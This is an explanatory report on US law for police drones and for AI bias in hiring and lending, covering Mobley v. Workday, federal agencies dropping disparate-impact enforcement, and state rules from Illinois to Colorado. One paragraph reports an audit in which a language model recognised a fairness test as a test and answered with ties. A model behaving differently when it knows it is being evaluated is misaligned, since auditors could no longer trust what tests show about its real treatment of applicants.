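In a "drone as first responder" programme, a drone waits on a rooftop launchpad. When someone calls 911, it flies to the address, often ahead of the officers, and streams video to a police office. Chula Vista's programme was the first. Brooklyn Park, Minnesota, started one in January 2026, as Karp (2026) reports in *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?*

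A drone pilot normally has to keep the aircraft in sight, so a department needs an FAA waiver to fly one across a city from a desk. The FAA simplified its waiver process in April 2025. By February 2026, more than 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies had received waivers under the new process, according to a list that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) obtained and published in July. The FAA had granted 976 waivers in the previous seven years.

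A waiver lets an agency start a programme but doesn't show that it has. Nobody has a reliable count of working programmes. CJTTEC, a criminal-justice research consortium, estimated that 1,700 police agencies used drones in some way but that only several dozen sent them out as first responders. Speakers at a University of Virginia conference put the number of public-safety drone programmes of all kinds above 7,000.

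AI makes these flights cheaper and the recordings more useful. Software can fly a drone to the scene, so one operator can manage several at once, and it can keep the camera on a moving person or car. In 2025 Flock Safety, which sells police cameras, added licence plate reading to its drones. Software can also search stored video for a red pickup truck in minutes, while an officer might need days to watch it all.

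Drones let police call off officers in about a quarter of responses, according to *2025*, a review of the year by Police1, a news site for officers. That frees officers for other calls, but the site is enthusiastic about the technology, and the figure doesn't show how many of those calls needed anyone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objects that departments win approval for drones by citing gunmen and car crashes, then send them to complaints about loud music and homeless people. It also cites leaked San Francisco police footage in which drones watched innocent people for minutes without being noticed.

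### What the FAA controls

Congress gave the FAA exclusive authority over aviation safety and the efficient use of airspace. According to the FAA's guidance for state and local governments, *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2023), this authority applies at every altitude, down to the ground, but covers only those two subjects. A state can therefore regulate what people do with drones in the air, as long as it isn't trying to regulate safety or traffic and leaves drones reasonable use of the airspace.

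By this test, a state can't license drone pilots, set altitude limits for safety, lay out drone highways, or even enforce its own copy of a federal safety rule. It can probably punish voyeurism, choose where drones take off and land, limit police face recognition, and require officers to get a warrant before using a drone for surveillance.

Laws that restrict drone flights to protect privacy are the difficult cases. The FAA thinks federal law would very likely override a ban over a whole city, because drones could no longer cross it. A low-altitude ban over a park or school would be more likely to survive. Companies with federal authority to carry goods between states have extra protection, because the 1978 statute that barred states from regulating airline fares also covers these companies' prices, routes and services.

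The guidance is not a regulation, so under *Wyeth* courts don't have to defer to it.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a rule, Part 108, that would open the airspace further by letting qualified operators routinely fly drones out of sight without a waiver for each case. The agency missed President Trump's deadline of February 1, 2026. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, attributes the delay to a dispute over whether a drone or a crewed aircraft should give way when they meet at low altitude. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the FAA sent a final rule to the White House for review on July 10. The agency had not published the text at that point.

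In 2023, only four federal departments could legally jam someone else's drone or bring it down. A defence bill that became law in December 2025 extended that power to state and local officers who complete federal training.

### Newton's ban and Texas's

In two court cases, the outcome depended heavily on the size of the area a state or city had closed to drones. In December 2016, Newton, Massachusetts, required owners to register their drones with the city and banned flights beyond the operator's sight. It also required the owner's permission for flights below 400 feet over private property, and the city's permission for flights at any height over public property. Michael Singer, who flew drones, sued the city.

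FAA rules generally keep small drones below 400 feet, but Newton required pilots to fly above 400 feet unless every property owner along the route agreed. Pilots without that permission could not obey both. In *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), Judge William Young of the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts struck down the four provisions Singer had challenged because they conflicted with federal law. The rest of the ordinance stood. Young did not hold that federal law preempts all local drone regulation, and he left Newton free to redraft. Newton appealed but then dropped the case, according to Rupprecht Law, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

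Texas makes it a crime to photograph a person or private property from a drone with intent to conduct surveillance. The law has more than twenty exceptions, including pictures taken with consent, pictures of people on public land, academic research and some police work, but it has none for journalism. Separate provisions forbid flights below 400 feet over prisons, large sports venues and critical infrastructure such as refineries.

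Press photographers challenged both parts. After one of them, Guillermo Calzada, flew a drone near an apartment fire, a police officer told him that his pictures broke state law and that publishing them would break it again. A trial judge ruled for the photographers on free speech grounds, but the Fifth Circuit ruled against them in *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2024), which binds federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

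The appeals court held that the no-fly provisions don't restrict speech. The filming provisions do, so Texas had to show that they serve an important interest and fit it reasonably closely. The court found that they met both requirements. It reasoned that the statute restricts how someone takes a picture, not what the picture shows, since a photographer could legally take the same picture from a helicopter or a tall ladder. The photographers had challenged the statute in all its uses, and such challenges are hard to win. Someone in Calzada's position could still argue that prosecuting a journalist for filming a fire is unconstitutional.

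The preemption claim concerned only the no-fly provisions. The judges rejected it because the FAA had declined in 2016 to include a preemption clause in its drone rules and had said that states might be better placed to handle some matters, including privacy. They also relied on the 2023 guidance, in which the FAA accepts some limits on low-altitude flights over critical infrastructure.

The law firm Wiley argues in *Fifth Circuit Shoots Down First Amendment and Preemption Arguments* that the court misread that guidance, and the criticism has some merit. The FAA approved of low-altitude limits that still let drones pass overhead, but a ban up to 400 feet, like Newton's, covers nearly all the height at which small drones may fly. The court also wrote that the FAA had never sought exclusive control over drones, but in the guidance the FAA claims exclusive control over safety and airspace efficiency.

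The results are still easy to reconcile, because a drone can avoid a refinery but not every house in Newton, and Texas exempts commercial operators who follow FAA rules from most of its no-fly provisions. A legislature that wants to protect privacy is safest regulating filming, and next safest closing small, specific areas to drones.

### Looking down into a back yard

Texas's filming law mainly protects people from their neighbours. Protection from the police starts with the Fourth Amendment, which covers the area immediately around a home (the curtilage) almost as strongly as the home itself. An officer needs a warrant to climb a back fence and look for evidence, but the Supreme Court has let police look into the same yard from the air without one.

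In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), officers flew at 1,000 feet over a yard with a ten-foot fence and saw marijuana with the naked eye. The Court held 5–4 that this was not a search, because anyone flying past could have seen the plants. In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), an officer looked into a greenhouse from a helicopter at 400 feet, and the Court again found no search, but without a majority opinion. Justice O'Connor, who supplied the fifth vote, thought legality should depend on whether the public flies at that height often enough to make an expectation of privacy unreasonable. Riley lost because he hadn't shown that such flights were rare.

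Neither case involved a drone or a zoom lens. A separate 1986 decision allowed the government to photograph a chemical plant with a sophisticated aerial camera, but the Court stressed that the site was not next to a home. Under O'Connor's test, people could lose their protection from police surveillance as delivery drones make low flights more common.

Alaska's courts have rejected this reasoning. In 2012, state troopers had a tip that John McKelvey was growing marijuana at his house in the woods near Fairbanks. They flew past at about 600 feet and photographed his greenhouse through a lens that magnified roughly nine times. The state argued that small planes are common in Alaska and that anyone can buy such a camera.

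In *State of Alaska v. McKelvey* (2024), the Alaska Supreme Court held that police need a warrant before they use an aircraft together with vision-enhancing equipment to observe a home's curtilage that is hidden from the ground. The court reasoned that a homeowner can put up a fence to block the view from the road but can't roof over the yard without losing the use of it. It also distinguished an aircraft passenger's glimpse from an officer's deliberate look through a powerful lens.

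The decision rests on the Alaska constitution, which expressly protects privacy, so it binds no other state. It leaves open whether police need a warrant to look from the air with the naked eye, though two justices would have required one. McKelvey's case involved a plane, but the court had drones in mind. It noted that expensive fuel had kept aerial snooping rare and that cheaper technology could change this. The decision may have little practical effect within Alaska, since a statute already restricted police drones. The state's public safety department told the Juneau Empire that its drone programme had always worked within the limits the court set.

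Courts in Hawaii and California have interpreted their state constitutions to restrict deliberate aerial surveillance of homes, while courts in South Dakota and Wisconsin have allowed police to use zoom lenses from the air. A homeowner's protection therefore depends heavily on the state, even though the same FAA rules govern the aircraft everywhere.

### Recording a whole city

*Ciraolo* and *Riley* each concern a single aerial observation. Software that searches stored video raises a different problem, which is how much police can learn by combining many recordings. The most important decision on that problem arose from a case in Baltimore.

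From May to October 2020, a company flying planes for the Baltimore police photographed about 90 percent of the city for up to twelve hours a day. The cameras took one image every second, each covering about 32 square miles and showing a person as a single dot. After a shooting or robbery, analysts could track the dots to find out where people at the scene had come from and where they went. The contract called for the company to keep the images for 45 days and provided for combining them with street cameras and licence-plate readers, which could help identify the people in them.

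Community activists sued, and in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) the full Fourth Circuit held 8–7 that accessing the stored data was a search and that running the programme without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. The court applied *Carpenter*, the phone-location case, and rejected the city's argument that people appeared only as anonymous dots, because movements such as leaving the same house each morning easily reveal identity. A study of phone records had found that four places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of users.

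The decision binds federal courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas. It doesn't forbid police to follow a suspect briefly from the air, and it doesn't specify how much footage is too much. A drone that flies only to emergencies records far less than Baltimore's planes did. But a department that makes fifty flights a day, keeps the video for a year and uses software to search all of it for one car would come much closer to the Baltimore programme.

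### Three state drone statutes

Legislatures can set clear rules where courts have left the law unclear. At least eighteen states require police to get a warrant for some drone surveillance. Florida and Illinois passed their statutes in 2013, and Minnesota passed its own in 2020. All three statutes start with a warrant requirement but add different provisions.

| | Florida | Illinois | Minnesota |
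|---|---|---|---|
| Main flights allowed without a warrant | Imminent danger, escaping suspects, missing people, crowds of 50 or more, traffic management, crime scenes | Similar emergencies, missing people, crime scenes, some public events, 911 calls if the only aim is to help victims or coordinate the response | Emergencies that threaten death or injury, public events with a heightened risk, suspected crime in a public area |
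| Time limit on keeping footage | No general limit | 30 days for most flights, unless it may be evidence | Seven days, unless it is part of an active criminal investigation |
| Consequence of a violation | Courts exclude the evidence from criminal trials, and people can sue the agency | Courts presume the evidence inadmissible in judicial and administrative proceedings | Courts exclude the evidence from criminal, civil and administrative proceedings against the person filmed, and people can sue the agency |

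The exceptions in all three are broad enough for police to send drones to serious emergencies, so first-responder programmes can continue under a warrant rule. The time limits matter more once software can search the footage. Florida's warrant requirement is strict, but a lawful flight there can produce video that stays searchable for years. Minnesota's seven-day limit prevents most later searches without requiring a judge to decide whether they are constitutional.

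Illinois deals most directly with AI. It bars police from running face recognition on drone footage, either during the flight or afterwards, except in a few emergencies. Minnesota forbids police to deploy a drone "with facial recognition" unless a warrant allows it, but that wording doesn't clearly cover software run on the recording afterwards.

California relies more on local politics. Its AB 481 requires police to announce that they want drones, adopt a policy before buying them and report on their use every year. That lets a city council refuse, but the procedure does little for residents if the council approves a permissive policy.

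The scope of the exclusion rule can decide a case, as it did for Todd and Heather Maxon in Michigan. Their township suspected them of storing too many junk cars, in breach of zoning rules and a 2008 settlement. Most of their land could not be seen from the road, so the township hired a drone operator, who photographed it three times in 2017 and 2018 without a warrant. An appeals court held in 2021 that the flights were an illegal search.

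In *Long Lake Township v. Maxon* (2024), the Michigan Supreme Court unanimously let the township use the drone pictures as evidence. It held that the exclusionary rule, which keeps illegally obtained evidence out of court, doesn't apply to a civil zoning or nuisance case in which the government seeks only an order governing future conduct. The court reasoned that the rule exists to deter police misconduct and that excluding the pictures would make it ignore a continuing violation. It expressly declined to decide whether the flights were a search.

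After this ruling, zoning inspectors have little reason to ask for a warrant. The Maxons could in theory sue for damages, but they would first have to show that the flights were a search, which the court did not decide. A statute as broad as Minnesota's would have avoided this problem if police had flown the drone, but it might not apply to a township's private contractor.

### One flight, step by step

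Suppose a caller in a Minnesota suburb reports a car crash with injuries. A police drone takes off from the fire station and films the dozen back yards it crosses on the way. One yard has a motorcycle under a tree. Three weeks later, a detective looking for a stolen motorcycle uses software to search the department's stored video for motorcycles.

A city decides whether to own a drone and where to base it, but the FAA decides how high it may fly and whether it may fly beyond the pilot's sight. A city council could tell the city's own pilots to stay above 200 feet for safety, because it would be managing its own fleet, but it couldn't impose the same rule on everyone else's drones.

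Minnesota law governs whether police may send the drone without a warrant. They may do so for a crash with injuries, but probably not for a noise complaint.

Under *Ciraolo* and *Riley*, an ordinary view of the yards from lawful airspace is probably not a search, although the Supreme Court has never applied either case to a drone. If the operator stopped to zoom in on the motorcycle, the officers would have a weaker argument that they hadn't conducted a search, and in Alaska they would need a warrant if the yard was hidden from the street. The department could avoid the issue by keeping the camera pointed at the horizon until the drone reached the crash.

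The detective's search should fail, because the department had to delete the video after seven days unless it was part of an active criminal investigation. Police may still have the video if they are investigating the driver for drunk driving, but the statute is unclear on whether a detective may use it to look for something else. Florida has no general deadline for deletion. The Fourth Amendment probably wouldn't stop the detective there either, since finding one object in one short clip reveals little about anyone's life. The answer could change if the software collected every appearance of the motorcycle's owner over six months of flights. In Maryland, the *Beautiful Struggle* decision would give the owner a strong argument that this was a search, but courts elsewhere could disagree.

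Suppose the software also detects a shed that the owner built without a permit, and the city sues to have it removed. If police kept the video too long, the owner would have a good argument under Minnesota's statute for excluding it, even though the case is civil. In Michigan, under *Maxon*, the city could probably use the video even if the flight had been unconstitutional.

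## Bias in hiring and lending software: federal retreat and state enforcement

Federal law covers discrimination much more fully than it covers drones or face recognition. Title VII and the federal statutes on age, disability, housing and credit already apply to software. In April 2025, however, President Trump told federal agencies to stop enforcing these laws against unintentional discrimination, the kind that software is most likely to cause. Several states have since tightened their own rules, and private lawyers are pursuing the main federal case, against the hiring software company Workday.

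### Unequal results from neutral data

Screening programs usually learn from examples. A developer gives the program records of people who did well at an employer, and the program finds the features that set them apart from everyone else. Deleting race, sex and age from the records does little if other details carry the same information. A graduation year reveals an applicant's age, and a zip code or a college can indicate race.

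Suppose a warehouse company trains a hiring program on its longest-serving staff, most of whom have never had a gap in employment. The program then passes applicants with unbroken work records. More women than men have taken time off to look after children, so 60 of 100 men pass but only 40 of 100 women. Nobody intended this result, and the program has no record of anyone's sex.

The usual first check is the four-fifths rule, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. It divides each group's pass rate by the rate of the most successful group and treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. In the warehouse example, the women's rate of 40 percent divided by the men's 60 percent gives 0.67.

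A ratio of 0.67 doesn't prove the company broke the law. With 100 applicants of each sex, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 200 tries. But if 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women had passed, the ratio would be the same and the gap could easily be due to chance. Even a real gap is lawful if the company can justify it under Title VII's three-step test. The ratio is also a poor measure of intent, although lawyers can use such data as indirect evidence of it, as the law firm Ogletree points out.

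A court could still find a disparate impact when the ratio is above 0.8. For example, if 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,000 of 10,000 women pass, the ratio is 0.83, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

### What audits have found

Researchers often test for hiring bias by sending out pairs of résumés that differ only in the name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles for real entry-level jobs and asked whether to call the applicant for a phone interview. In each pair, one profile had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose applicants with white names 2.1 percentage points more often, a slightly bigger gap than an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at large American companies.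 None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and most of the later models also favoured women.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found even less evidence of racial bias. The researchers sent 40,726 requests to five current models, asking them to rate, accept or rank applicants for jobs, loans and emergency care. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no statistically significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups. Being first on the list helped a candidate about as much as any racial difference they measured. When they showed a model the same application under four names, it always declared a tie, and when they asked, it nearly always identified the exercise as a test of fairness. An auditor who submits identical résumés may therefore learn little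 about how a model treats real ones.

These results suggest that bias against Black-sounding names has mostly disappeared from current language models, but they don't show that hiring products are fair, because a product can disadvantage a group without seeing a name. The best evidence of this comes from the company pymetrics, whose software scored applicants on how they played online games. The games measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, a model compared the applicant's play with that of at least 50 people already doing the work.

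*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 4 million real applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. The company whose software assessed the applicants had tried to remove bias from every model it built. Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But about 11 percent of the individual jobs with enough data failed the rule for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Those jobs received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates.

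About 60 percent of applicants hadn't given their race. Bommasani and colleagues also didn't test whether the games predicted performance, so some of these employers might have been able to justify their models. But the study shows how a vendor can report a reassuring average while particular employers use models that fail. It also found that 4 percent of people who applied for ten jobs were recommended for none, more than if the decisions had been independent. Someone who does badly with one recruiter gains less by trying another if both use the same vendor.

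Decades of résumé experiments show that human recruiters are biased too. But *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya, 2026), one of the few direct comparisons of recruiters and software, found that recruiters on a working recruitment platform who searched for candidates themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the software's.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's recruitment platform and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard much like the one he was already doing there as a contractor. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

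Workday answered that it only supplies software, while the federal statutes cover employers. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that defence in July 2024 in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one. If Workday's customers had handed it the job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others, as Mobley alleged, Workday was their agent and could be liable. A company that sells spreadsheets would not be an agent, even if an employer used one to filter out everyone over forty, because the spreadsheet plays no part in choosing whom to hire.

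At the hearing, Lin had described a hypothetical vendor whose software secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the filter. Lin reasoned that if vendors were exempt, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

But she dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination because he offered no facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, knowing that a tool has unequal effects isn't enough. The rest of his case therefore depends on disparate impact, the doctrine the administration wants to end.

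In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite others to join his age claim in a nationwide collective action, a group lawsuit that covers only people who sign up. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) identifies a question common to all members, whether Workday's AI recommendations put applicants over forty at a disadvantage. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Workday had said that its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period and that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep applicants from hearing about the case.

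The age claim has a legal weakness. Two federal appeals courts, covering six states in the Midwest and the South, have held that the federal age statute allows disparate-impact claims by employees but not by job applicants. Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point early (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026). Workday could raise it again after a final judgment.

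The applicants also have trouble getting evidence. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data confidential because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. A company that tests its software through its lawyers can therefore find bias that applicants may never learn about.

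More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs have asked to represent much larger classes on race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed those classes and asked Lin to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined, since each customer decides whether to turn the features on. The company also says the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

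The outcomes reported in that comparison were rejection or silence, which is what most applicants get from any employer. The comparison would be strong evidence for Workday if it had instead measured how often each group of employers rejected older applicants. The data Workday handed over contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If Workday wins, each of the 15,000 will have to sue alone or give up, and few lawyers would take a case against Workday over one rejected application.

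### What the federal agencies did

On April 23, 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, review pending cases and begin repealing the relevant regulations. Its effect on each area of law depends on whether the rule against disparate impact comes from Congress, the courts or the agencies.

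| Federal law | Source of the disparate-impact rule | What the administration did |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII (employment) | Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991 | The EEOC moved to close workers' complaints and repeal its guidelines |
| Title VI (recipients of federal money) | Agency regulations | The Justice Department repealed its own regulations in December 2025 |
| Fair Housing Act | The Supreme Court read it into the statute in 2015 | The housing department proposed to rescind its regulations |
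| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Mainly a federal regulation, since the statute doesn't mention it | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved in November 2025 to remove it |

The Justice Department could act alone on Title VI because the Supreme Court had interpreted that statute to forbid only intentional discrimination. It issued its final rule without taking public comment. Because the department also approves other agencies' Title VI regulations, the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program expects more repeals. Lenders also have much less reason to fear a federal case over unintentional bias, though a later administration could try to restore the credit regulation.

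The EEOC can stop enforcing parts of Title VII, though it can't repeal the law. In September 2025 Bloomberg Law reported that the agency would close workers' disparate-impact complaints. Democrats on the House Education and Workforce Committee cited the report in a letter to the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. A worker whose complaint the EEOC closes can still sue, but must find a lawyer and pay for statistical work that the agency might have done. The EEOC can still bring cases of intentional discrimination, like the one that iTutorGroup settled in 2023.

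On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII's disparate-impact provisions was unconstitutional. It singled out the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. In October the EEOC withdrew its 2012 guidance on screening out applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). By then it had also sent its repeal of the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The agency planned for the repeal to take effect in January 2027. The repeal wouldn't bind the other agencies that use the guidelines, according to the National Law Review.

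Repealing the guidelines would leave Title VII's three-step test in place, and courts could still use the four-fifths ratio as a rule of thumb. Employers would lose detailed federal advice on how to show that an employment test is related to a job. The EEOC's July 2026 proposal to stop requiring employers to report the race and sex of their workers may matter more in practice (EEOC, 2026). Those reports help investigators notice companies whose staff looks very different from the local workforce, so a biased screening program would be harder to spot without them.

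### Does the law push employers towards quotas?

The administration argues that liability for unequal results makes employers consider race. An employer that fears a lawsuit over racial disparities in its hiring can protect itself by hiring to reduce them, which treats individuals differently because of their race and may itself be illegal. Justice Antonin Scalia made a similar argument in 2009, warning that disparate-impact law would eventually conflict with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

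The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, adds in *Restoring Equal Treatment Under the Law* (2026) that almost any neutral policy affects some groups more than others, so regulators can choose their targets. It criticizes the EEOC for leaving college-degree requirements alone despite their large racial effects. That criticism is fair, but it supports enforcing the disparate-impact rule more consistently at least as well as it supports abolishing it, since *Griggs* struck down a diploma requirement.

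The NAACP Legal Defense Fund and other civil-rights groups reply that the law has never punished employers for unequal numbers alone, because employers can keep any requirement the job really needs. They also argue that people seldom leave proof of a discriminatory motive. AARP, which represents older Americans, has backed disparate-impact claims in Mobley's case, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former leaders of federal agencies called the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers. The opinion doesn't bind judges, so employers can still face private suits even if the EEOC doesn't act.

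The warehouse company shows why the fear of quotas is only partly justified. It couldn't lawfully lower the pass mark for women, because in 1991 Congress also banned adjusting test scores by race or sex. But it could treat every applicant alike by dropping employment gaps from the model, then test whether the program still picked good workers. The administration's concern is more realistic when an employer can't find such an alternative and is unsure whether a court would accept its justification.

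The civil-rights groups have the better argument about software, because a program has no motive and its developer can truthfully say that nobody meant to exclude anyone. If federal law reached only intentional discrimination, Mobley would have no federal claim left, whatever the data eventually showed.

### State rules on results

Illinois, California and New Jersey all hold employers responsible for discriminatory results. Illinois's HB 3773, in force since January 2026, amends the state's civil-rights act to forbid employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. It also bars them from using zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait, and requires them to tell workers and applicants when they use AI for these decisions. Workers can file a complaint with the state's human rights department and can sue after doing so.

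California's Civil Rights Council took a similar approach in regulations that took effect in October 2025. Employers must keep data from automated decisions for four years, long enough for a rejected applicant to obtain it in a lawsuit. A court can consider whether an employer tested its software for bias and how it responded to the results, so a company that tested carefully has a better defence. A vendor that carries out a traditional hiring task, such as screening, also counts as the employer's agent.

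Because Workday has its headquarters in California, the state's law can cover applicants who live elsewhere. In June 2026, Judge Lin let applicants use California's civil-rights statute against Workday because they alleged that it designed and ran its tools in the state. She held that a state regulating conduct within its borders isn't applying its law outside them, wherever the applicant lives, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. If higher courts agree, a Texan whom Workday's software screens out of a job in Ohio could sue under California law. A vendor could avoid such suits by moving its operations out of California, at some cost.

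New Jersey's civil-rights division adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025, while federal agencies were repealing theirs. New Jersey's rules cover employment, housing, lending and public accommodations, and they apply to automated tools that employers or landlords buy from vendors. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

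Texas took the opposite approach in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since January 2026. The act forbids developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and under its terms a disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent. Only the attorney general can enforce it, after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The act would cover Lin's imaginary vendor with the secret filter, but probably not a vendor that learned its program was rejecting too many women and kept selling it. Texas's older employment statute still allows disparate-impact claims against employers, so the new act adds little protection but also removes little.

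These laws differ, but an employer can comply with all of them by testing its software, keeping records and telling applicants that it uses the software. Texas doesn't forbid any of that. State laws are more likely to conflict with federal law than with each other. Title VII's savings clause doesn't protect a state law that requires or permits something Title VII forbids, and Trump's order told the attorney general to consider whether federal law preempts state disparate-impact rules. A state that applies much the same disparate-impact test as Title VII has a strong argument against preemption as long as Congress keeps that test.

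### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools to screen candidates to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants in advance. The audit reports the same kind of ratio as the four-fifths rule, by sex and race but not by age or disability. The law relies on publicity and sets no minimum ratio, so the warehouse company could publish its ratio of 0.67 and keep using the program.

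Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in early 2024 and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools. The law also covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with a bad ratio has good reason to decide that it doesn't, because publishing the figure would give potential plaintiffs evidence.

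The city could correct this by investigating, but it has done little. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Mills notes that fines can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, but a company that expects no inspection has little reason to worry about them.

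The audits can also mislead, because the city lets a vendor pool data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues warn that pooling hides the differences they found between jobs. An audit of pymetrics's pooled figures would have shown the ratio of 0.90. Requiring a separate ratio for each job with enough applicants would fix this, at little extra cost to a vendor that already holds the data.

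### A lender's model as an unfair practice

Massachusetts has shown that a state can act against biased software without a statute on AI. In July 2025 its attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. She alleged that Earnest had broken the state's consumer-protection law and fair-lending law by judging applicants with AI models it had not tested for unequal results.

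One of Earnest's models used the loan default rate among former students of the applicant's college, so two applicants with the same income and credit history could get different scores. Black and Hispanic students are more likely to attend colleges with high default rates, so the state said the model put them at a disadvantage. A college's default rate may well help to predict repayment, and a court would have had to decide whether that justified the harm. The state also alleged that Earnest had automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status and had given some people inaccurate reasons for being turned down.

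Earnest admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to test its models for bias, put written controls on its use of AI and report regularly to the attorney general. The payment is small for a lender, but the testing requirement goes further than what New York City requires of employers, because Earnest must also address any problems it finds.

A state ban on unfair practices is useful because it doesn't depend on the federal credit regulation. Every state has one, and in 2009 the Supreme Court held that states may enforce their own fair-lending laws in court, even against national banks. But the Earnest case settled, so no judge decided whether failing to test a model is unfair under the Massachusetts statute. Another lender could fight the claim, and an attorney general who shares the administration's view of disparate impact wouldn't bring it.

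## Colorado's algorithmic-discrimination law and the federal challenge to it

In the Earnest case, the Massachusetts attorney general had to apply general consumer-protection and lending statutes to an untested AI model. Colorado's 2024 act would have explicitly required companies in many industries to check for bias in the software they use for important decisions about people, even if nobody had complained. The legislature delayed the act once, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law about notices and appeals, before any court had ruled on the original.

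### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied mainly to AI that made a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident, or was a substantial factor in one. It listed eight areas for these decisions: education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. A program that only recommended a rejection could be a substantial factor even if a person made the final decision.

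The act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. It therefore covered disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. It was unclear whether "unlawful" meant only discrimination that other statutes already prohibited. If so, the act added precautions but prohibited no new kind of discrimination. Otherwise, companies had to guess which unequal results the state would object to.

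Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. If a company fulfilled the act's detailed duties, a court would presume it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

### One loan application

Suppose Rosa, who lives in Denver, applies for a $10,000 loan from an online lender with 200 employees. The act exempted banks whose examiners already held them to equivalent rules, but this lender isn't a bank. It scores applicants out of 100 using another company's program, which, like Earnest's model, considers how often former students of the applicant's college default. The lender refuses anyone who scores below 60, and Rosa scores 54.

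The 2024 act would have required the developer to tell the lender what kind of data it had trained the program on, what the program shouldn't be used for, how it had tested for bias and what it had done to reduce it. The developer would also have had to publish a summary of how it managed the risk of discrimination. If it later found that the program had probably discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every lender it knew was using the program.

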